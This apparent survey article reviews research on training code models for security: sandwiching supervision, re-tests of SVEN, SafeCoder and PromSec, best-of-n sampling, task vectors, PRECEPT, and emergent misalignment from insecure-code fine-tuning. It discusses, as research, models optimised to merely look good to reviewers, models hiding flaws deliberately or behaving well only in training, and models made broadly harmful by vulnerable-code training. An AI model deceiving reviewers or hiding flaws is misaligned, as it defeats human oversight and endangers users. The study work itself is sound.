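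Xu and colleagues found that models could often repair flaws in their own code once an analyser had described them, and GPT-5.4 could successfully attack programs that it had just written. Such a model has knowledge that it did not use while writing, which is the situation Cotra described. Training can use that knowledge by basing the reward on an attacker's results, which a non-expert can check by running the attack. This is probably the most promising form of supervision for flaws that a model can find but still writes. Flaws that it cannot find still require a better attacker or a human specialist.

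### Objections

A critic of Cotra's proposal thought people would end up training models to look good. If reviewers cannot recognise a bad answer, a model gets the same feedback for a good answer as for one that only seems good, which is often easier to produce. He also thought projects that did this would give the most impressive demonstrations, since their results would look good to investors and engineers too. He gave an 80% chance that nobody would solve the sandwiching problem across subjects without a major conceptual advance.

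Cotra replied that researchers had put little effort into the problem and that nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. The critic answered that very similar problems provided plenty of evidence. Business owners who know no law have hired lawyers to write contracts for centuries, yet he still expected an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract than one relying on a lawyer. The same happens when product designers who cannot program work with engineers who do not know what the designers want.

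Security gives some support to both of them. Running attacks keeps reviewers from being fooled about the flaws those attacks expose, a protection that a business owner reading a contract doesn't have. The critic's point still holds for everything else. Code with long comments about safety, several layers of input checks and a tidy structure will impress a reviewer who cannot tell whether the checks are the right ones. In the SecureVibe study, adding a protection of any kind to a program had no measurable relation to passing the security test, so a reviewer who rewarded visible caution would have rewarded the wrong thing.

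Another commenter worried that such tasks would be too easy to teach researchers much about alignment, since they could get a model to give expert medical advice, for example, by fine-tuning it on expert medical advice. Cotra answered that imitation would not be enough if the model was supposed to do better than the people who trained it. The worry is justified for much of the work on secure code so far. Training on thousands of specialists' repairs may produce a safer product, but it doesn't teach researchers how to supervise a model that has surpassed the specialists. A project can still do both if the researchers keep the expert data out of training and use it only to check the result.

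That choice also separates this research from ordinary product development. Cotra expected companies to pick the easiest profitable tasks and hire the best reviewers they could find, whereas researchers who use sandwiching deliberately make the job harder by choosing less capable reviewers. A company that sells a code model has little reason to train it with reviewers who know nothing about security.

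Some alignment researchers who read a draft of her argument would have preferred to look inside the model. One complained that nobody could locate the medical knowledge in GPT-3 or make the model apply it, and that training it on better feedback still treats it as a black box. For code, the equivalent would be a tool that shows whether the model has recognised an injection risk while it writes a query. Such a tool could distinguish a model that never recognised the risk from one that did and wrote the vulnerable query anyway, which no test of the finished code can do.

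The difference matters most if a model hides flaws on purpose. Cotra conceded that her projects were not designed for a model that behaves well only during training. Researchers could still practise on an artificial case by telling one copy of a model to hide a flaw in its code and measuring how often assisted non-experts find it. Bowman and colleagues see a similar advantage in debate, where even a normally helpful model must make the best case for a wrong answer if assigned to defend it.

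Finally, Cotra did not share the 2021 proposal's enthusiasm for work on rare failures. She thought reliability work was valuable but not especially important for reducing long-term risks from AI, and if anything slightly less exciting than getting models to surpass their trainers. She thought most of it does not involve tasks that people find hard to judge. A larger academic field was already working on it, and companies would have to make their products fairly reliable anyway to sell them.

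Her first reason applies less to security than to, say, stopping a model from using racist slurs, which anyone can recognise. A missing permission check can be severe without being visible to the person who approves the code. The market evidence is mixed. In Endor Labs' tests, the security share of Anthropic's models barely changed from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6 while their functional scores rose, so customers evidently bought working code without insisting that it be secure. The later rise in the security share fits her expectation better.

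The two goals also require different experiments. A few hundred programs might be enough to compare assisted non-experts with specialists, because the difference between the groups could be large. Showing that the rate of severe failures is close to zero takes tens of thousands of programs, too many for specialists to review by hand. Even if sandwiching succeeds completely, so that non-experts supervise as well as any specialist, the model could still fail in ways too rare for either group to have seen.

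## Independent re-tests and side effects of security training

Most of the evidence for the training methods comes from the people who developed them. They chose the prompts, checks and baselines, and a choice that happens to suit one method can make it look better than it is. Other researchers have since re-tested some of these methods by rewording the requests, running the generated code, and comparing the results with ways of getting secure code without retraining the model. They usually found smaller gains.

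### Rewording the request

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) re-tested SVEN and SafeCoder using the prefixes and trained model their developers released. It also tested PromSec, which does not train the code model. PromSec has GPT-3.5 write a program, looks for flaws with a static analyser, repairs them with a separate network, and turns the repaired code into a better prompt. It repeats these steps until the analyser finds no flaws or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

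The researchers first kept each developer's own tasks and checks and had GPT-4o change only the text around the code. In one version, it rewrote the comments as a beginner's informal question. In another, it reversed the security advice, changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation". The table shows the share of programs in which CodeQL found no flaw.

| Comments in the prompt | SVEN, CodeGen 2.7B | SafeCoder, CodeLlama-7B |
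|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.7% | 89.0% |
| A single comment, as a short question | about 92% | 86.4% |
| Beginner's question | about 85% | 86.3% |
| Security advice reversed | 80.6% | 80.6% |

The last row is the least fair to the methods, because a model that obeys a comment to disable input validation is following instructions. The beginner's question is for the same program as before, so the losses of 9 and 3 points are a better measure of sensitivity to wording. Even the lowest scores are well above the 59.1% and 66.6% that the developers reported for the models without security training, which suggests that most of the gain survived. This comparison is rough, because the trained models were given reworded prompts and the untrained ones were given ordinary prompts.

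The reversed advice also weakened SVEN's vulnerable prefix, raising the share of secure programs from 35.2% to 46.3%. Tessa and colleagues conclude that the methods learned to associate familiar wording with secure code rather than learning the underlying principles. The results fit this explanation, but they show only that the prefixes have less effect on unfamiliar prompts.

PromSec's score rose under every change, from 88% to as much as 98% when the researchers added code that never runs. They suggest that more complicated input triggers more rounds of repair. They distrusted the scores, which came from a single static analyser, so they also ran the programs.

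### Secure programs that do not work

The second part of the study used 67 Python tasks from CodeSecEval, a benchmark whose tests check both functionality and security. SVEN and SafeCoder made ten attempts at each task.

| Method | CodeQL finds no flaw | Passes the executed tests | Does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

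With the beginner's question, the share that passed the tests fell to 2.1% for SVEN, 1.3% for SafeCoder and 4.8% for PromSec. SafeCoder also returned no code in more than half its attempts.

Some of the failures are less serious than they seem. When a task required a function called `create_private_key`, PromSec wrote a script that generates a sound 2,048-bit key and prints it. The program failed the tests because it had no function with that name. In another task, PromSec's code looked for a value in the wrong part of a web request and crashed. CodeQL, another analyser and GPT-4o had all judged that second program secure.

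The paper also reports a stricter "consensus" rate, the share of programs that pass the tests and satisfy every checker. The consensus rates for SVEN (7.0%) and SafeCoder (10.2%) are higher than the shares that passed the tests, which is impossible if passing the tests is required. These rates are almost identical to the shares of programs that GPT-4o rated secure, so the test results in the table are safer to rely on.

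A bigger problem is that these joint results include no scores for CodeGen or CodeLlama without security training. Both models are weak by current standards and might have failed most of the CodeSecEval tasks anyway. The low joint rates therefore show that CodeQL classified far too much code as secure, but they don't show that security training broke the code.

*Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker et al., 2024) re-tested SVEN against the original CodeGen on 33 prompts covering the flaw types in SVEN's training data. On 11 of them, SVEN's code was at least as secure as CodeGen's, but a smaller share of its programs were both secure and correct. For a prompt requesting a web page that greets a visitor by name, all of SVEN's programs were secure, compared with 22.8% of CodeGen's, but only 4% were both secure and correct, compared with 18% of CodeGen's.

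The largest drop in the joint pass rate, 74%, came on a prompt about deleting an email address from a database. On a very similar task, He and Vechev had reported a perfect security score for the secure prefix. Fu and colleagues found that SVEN was more likely than CodeGen to leave the SQL query incomplete, which prevents injection but stops the program from working.

### Fine-tuning compared with choosing from four attempts

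SVEN and SafeCoder are early methods. Later ones reward code both for working and for being secure. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, tested this later kind of training on two current open-weight models, the 31- and 26-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 4. His comparison was also fairer to the untrained models than those in most earlier studies.

His baseline was best-of-n sampling. The model writes n programs for a task, and a script discards those that fail the example tests in the prompt. Of the rest, it keeps the program with the lowest weighted count of static analyser warnings. The script does not use the hidden tests that determine the final score.

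Kadam fine-tuned both models in three ways. The first used demonstrations that passed their tests without analyser warnings. The second used direct preference optimisation on pairs of working programs, where the preferred program had fewer warnings. The third used reinforcement learning (GRPO), with a reward for passing the tests without warnings. The analysers covered style and maintainability as well as security, so the training was broader than SafeCoder's or SecureVibe's. Each trained model also got four attempts and the same selection script.

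In the table, "flagged" is the share of programs in which an analyser found a security issue. The CWEval and BaxBench figures are the share of programs that passed both functional and security tests when run. With analyser feedback, an untrained model revises its program up to three times after seeing the warnings.

| Method | 31B flagged | 31B CWEval | 31B BaxBench | 26B flagged | 26B CWEval | 26B BaxBench |
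|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 44.8% | 49.5% | 33.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% | 30.2% |
| Untrained, best of four | 35.6% | 55.4% | 40.1% | 38.3% | 50.4% | 37.1% |
| Untrained, analyser feedback | 15.4% | 56.3% | 38.4% | 16.5% | 52.7% | 36.3% |
| Demonstrations, best of four | 32.1% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 30.8% | 55.8% | 37.6% |
| Preferences, best of four | 28.5% | 54.8% | 39.4% | 29.9% | 56.4% | 35.9% |
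| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 27.7% | 56.2% | 38.2% | 28.9% | 53.2% | 38.5% |

Training clearly reduced the number of flagged programs. On the executed tests, however, no trained model differed from the untrained best-of-four result by more than the margin of error (7 to 8 points on CWEval and about 4 on BaxBench). Analyser feedback, which does not change the model, did about as well on those tests and left far fewer warnings.

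With only one attempt, the 26-billion-parameter model scored 47.4% on CWEval after reinforcement learning and 47.3% without it. Its improvement with four attempts therefore came almost entirely from having several programs to choose from, although training is supposed to make repeated attempts unnecessary. The margins of error are wide enough to allow a modest benefit from training, and a reward that included security tests might have worked better than one based on analyser warnings.

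Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model, retraining those that involve training. Of the 29 aimed at security, 23 produced fewer detections than best-of-n under CyberSecEval's static rules, but only 6 had a higher joint pass rate on CWEval. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. PromSec did much better than in the earlier re-test, with a joint pass rate of 57.8% compared with 47.9% for a single attempt. But best-of-n reached 57.1% with fewer calls to the model.

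Kadam's review describes other studies with similar findings. In a user study of a code-revision system called CORE, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL. Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with earlier methods and found that the earlier methods often lowered the combined rate of safety and functionality by 14% to 54%.

Kadam is the study's sole author and his employer, Cerby, paid for it, so a replication by someone else would be useful. However, the main security result depends on executed tests, which leave little to his judgement.

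### Whether training costs general skill

After security training, the 31-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval+, a well-known set of programming problems, fell from 96.1% to between 85.5% and 88.3%, depending on the training method. But its score on programming contests held after 1 July 2026, which it cannot have seen, barely changed, from 27.7% before training to between 27.3% and 28.1% afterwards.

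Kadam suggests that the model may have memorised HumanEval+ problems and lost some of those answers during fine-tuning, or that a score of 96% may have had little room to change except by falling. The smaller model started at 89.2% and ended between 88.7% and 92.9%. A drop on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that security training has damaged a model's programming ability, although the contest results could not have shown a loss smaller than about six points.

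The choice of model mattered more than any of the training. With a single attempt and none of Kadam's training, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.9% on CWEval and 58.5% on BaxBench. Across 13 current models, CWEval scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on the new contests. That correlation does not show whether the stronger models write safer code because of general skill or undisclosed security training.

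Opus 5.5 passed the functional tests on 94.6% of SusVibes tasks and both the functional and security tests on 56.5%, so about 60% of its working solutions also passed the security tests. This supports Endor Labs' finding of a recent rise. But the SusVibes score may include solutions that the model remembered, which Endor Labs tries to exclude from its own results.

### Adding and subtracting what training changed

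Secure demonstrations teach a model programming style as well as security. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, try to separate the two. They fine-tune one copy of a model on the repaired programs from SVEN's 803 pairs and another copy on the vulnerable ones. Subtracting the original model's parameters from each copy's gives a task vector, which is a record of everything that the training changed:

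```text
τ_sec = W_sec − W_base

τ_vul = W_vul − W_base

W_new = W_base + τ_sec − θ · τ_vul
```

W stands for all of a model's parameters, and θ sets how much of the vulnerable copy's change to subtract. When θ is 0, the result is the copy that learned from secure code.

In an invented example, a model has a single parameter, which starts at 0.50. Ordinary fine-tuning might move it to 0.56 in the secure copy and 0.55 in the vulnerable one, because both copies mostly learn the same coding style. With θ at 1, the new value is 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.05 = 0.51, so the subtraction cancels most of the secure copy's change. If training concentrates on the tokens that differ between the two programs, the copies might move to 0.56 and 0.45. The new value is then 0.50 + 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.61, so the subtraction adds to the secure copy's change.

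After ordinary fine-tuning of two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 96% of the parameter changes (by a weighted count) had the same direction in both copies. With a preference loss that emphasises the differing tokens, the figure was 17%. This is direct evidence that most of what a model learns from an ordinary demonstration is unrelated to security. The separation was weaker in the two StarCoder2 models, where about half of the changes still had the same direction.

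Wang, Das and colleagues' method raised the joint pass rate by 2.1 to 36.0 points across six models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, and by up to 39.1 points on types of flaw that were not in the training data. The test had only 17 scenarios for the trained types and 12 for the others, so a single scenario can move a score by about 6 points on the trained types and 8 on the others. The researchers report that their method beat earlier ones on five of the six models and needed less computation than the most demanding of them. The method is still a form of fine-tuning, and other researchers would need to confirm its advantage over standard security fine-tuning.

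### Teaching an agent through written principles

Fu and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and instead wrote rules for each prompt that restrict what the model can generate. According to Kadam, this lowered Llama3-8B's functional pass rate from 82.2% to 72.2%, and someone has to know in advance which flaw each prompt might cause.

*PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents written advice instead. It first checks whether agents learn from their own mistakes. Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code, all running on the same Qwen3.6 model, wrote working but vulnerable programs and were then shown the security tests their programs had failed. The agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws. In a new session, they introduced the same type of flaw in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

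When the fix was still in the conversation, the rate on a variant of the same problem fell from 36.7% to 13.9%, but it did not fall on a different problem with the same type of flaw. The agents saved notes about the fix only when the researchers asked, and nearly half of those notes were about particular functions or fields in the original task.

General advice also helped little. The researchers gave the agents secure coding principles from OWASP, an organisation that promotes software security, and measured how often the agents' code worked but was vulnerable.

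| Advice | Vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 27.5% |
| All 218 OWASP principles | 24.2% |
| Only the relevant principles | 23.3% |
| Relevant principle, restated for that class of code | 16.7% |
| Instructions written for the particular task | 6.9% |

For `find_user`, a general principle might be to treat all input as untrusted. A more specific principle, for its class of code, might be that any function that looks up records by an outside value must pass that value to the database separately from the query. The agent can see where the specific version applies and can still use it for functions other than `find_user`.

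PRECEPT writes such principles automatically. An agent attempts training tasks that have functional and security tests, and the system classifies each failure. For example, the relevant principle may be missing, or so strict that the agent's code rejects valid input. The system then drafts a revision of the principles that leaves out the details of the task. It keeps the revision only if, in new runs, the agent's code is more secure and works about as often as before. Like reinforcement learning, PRECEPT uses test results to choose what to keep, but it stores the lessons as text that a developer can read, correct or delete.

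On new groups of tasks, 97.1% to 98.5% of the agents' working programs were secure, up from about 80%. The strongest competing method reached 87.7%. The joint pass rate rose less, by 8.9 to 11.6 points. In new sessions after a fix, the rate of repeated flaws fell from 26.7% to 11.5%. The rate was 15.0% for agents that used their own notes.

These are large gains for a method that changes no parameters. But the main comparisons are with unaided agents, published principles and other ways of letting agents learn from experience, so they do not show whether PRECEPT matches a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3.6 on the same tasks. Kadam's best-of-four sampling and analyser feedback also leave the model unchanged, and the evidence that they match fine-tuning is stronger because he tested them on the same models and benchmarks as fine-tuning.

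### When vulnerable examples change more than the code

Several training methods deliberately use vulnerable code. SafeCoder and ProSec train a model to be less likely to write it, while the task-vector method trains a separate copy of the model to write it. A 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues suggests that training a model to write vulnerable code can have effects well outside programming.

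*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several safety-trained models on assistant answers containing vulnerable code. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. It was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

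Two comparisons help narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on insecure code presented as educational. For example, a user might ask for a database lookup for a website and receive the version of `find_user` that pastes in the name, with no warning. In the educational version, the user would ask for a vulnerable function to show to a security class. The assistant could give the same answer both times, but it would put the user at risk only in the first case, because in the second the user wanted vulnerable code.

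The vulnerable code alone therefore cannot explain the change. An unexplained vulnerability may look like the work of an assistant that doesn't care about its user's interests, and fine-tuning may strengthen that broader indifference along with the tendency to write insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of earlier safety training. An explanation based on erosion also has to account for why the educational examples did not cause it.

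The context of a vulnerable example matters when developers collect training data. If they want a model to learn to produce such code, perhaps for teaching or for testing an analyser, the request should make that purpose clear. They should also check how the model answers questions unrelated to code, because no security benchmark would reveal problems there. The experiment is not evidence against SafeCoder or ProSec, since both train the model to avoid the vulnerable version.

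The models fine-tuned on secure code served as a control, and they showed only that this training did not produce the harmful answers. They are not evidence that secure code makes a model behave better in general, because a model that already behaves well on such questions has little room to improve on them.
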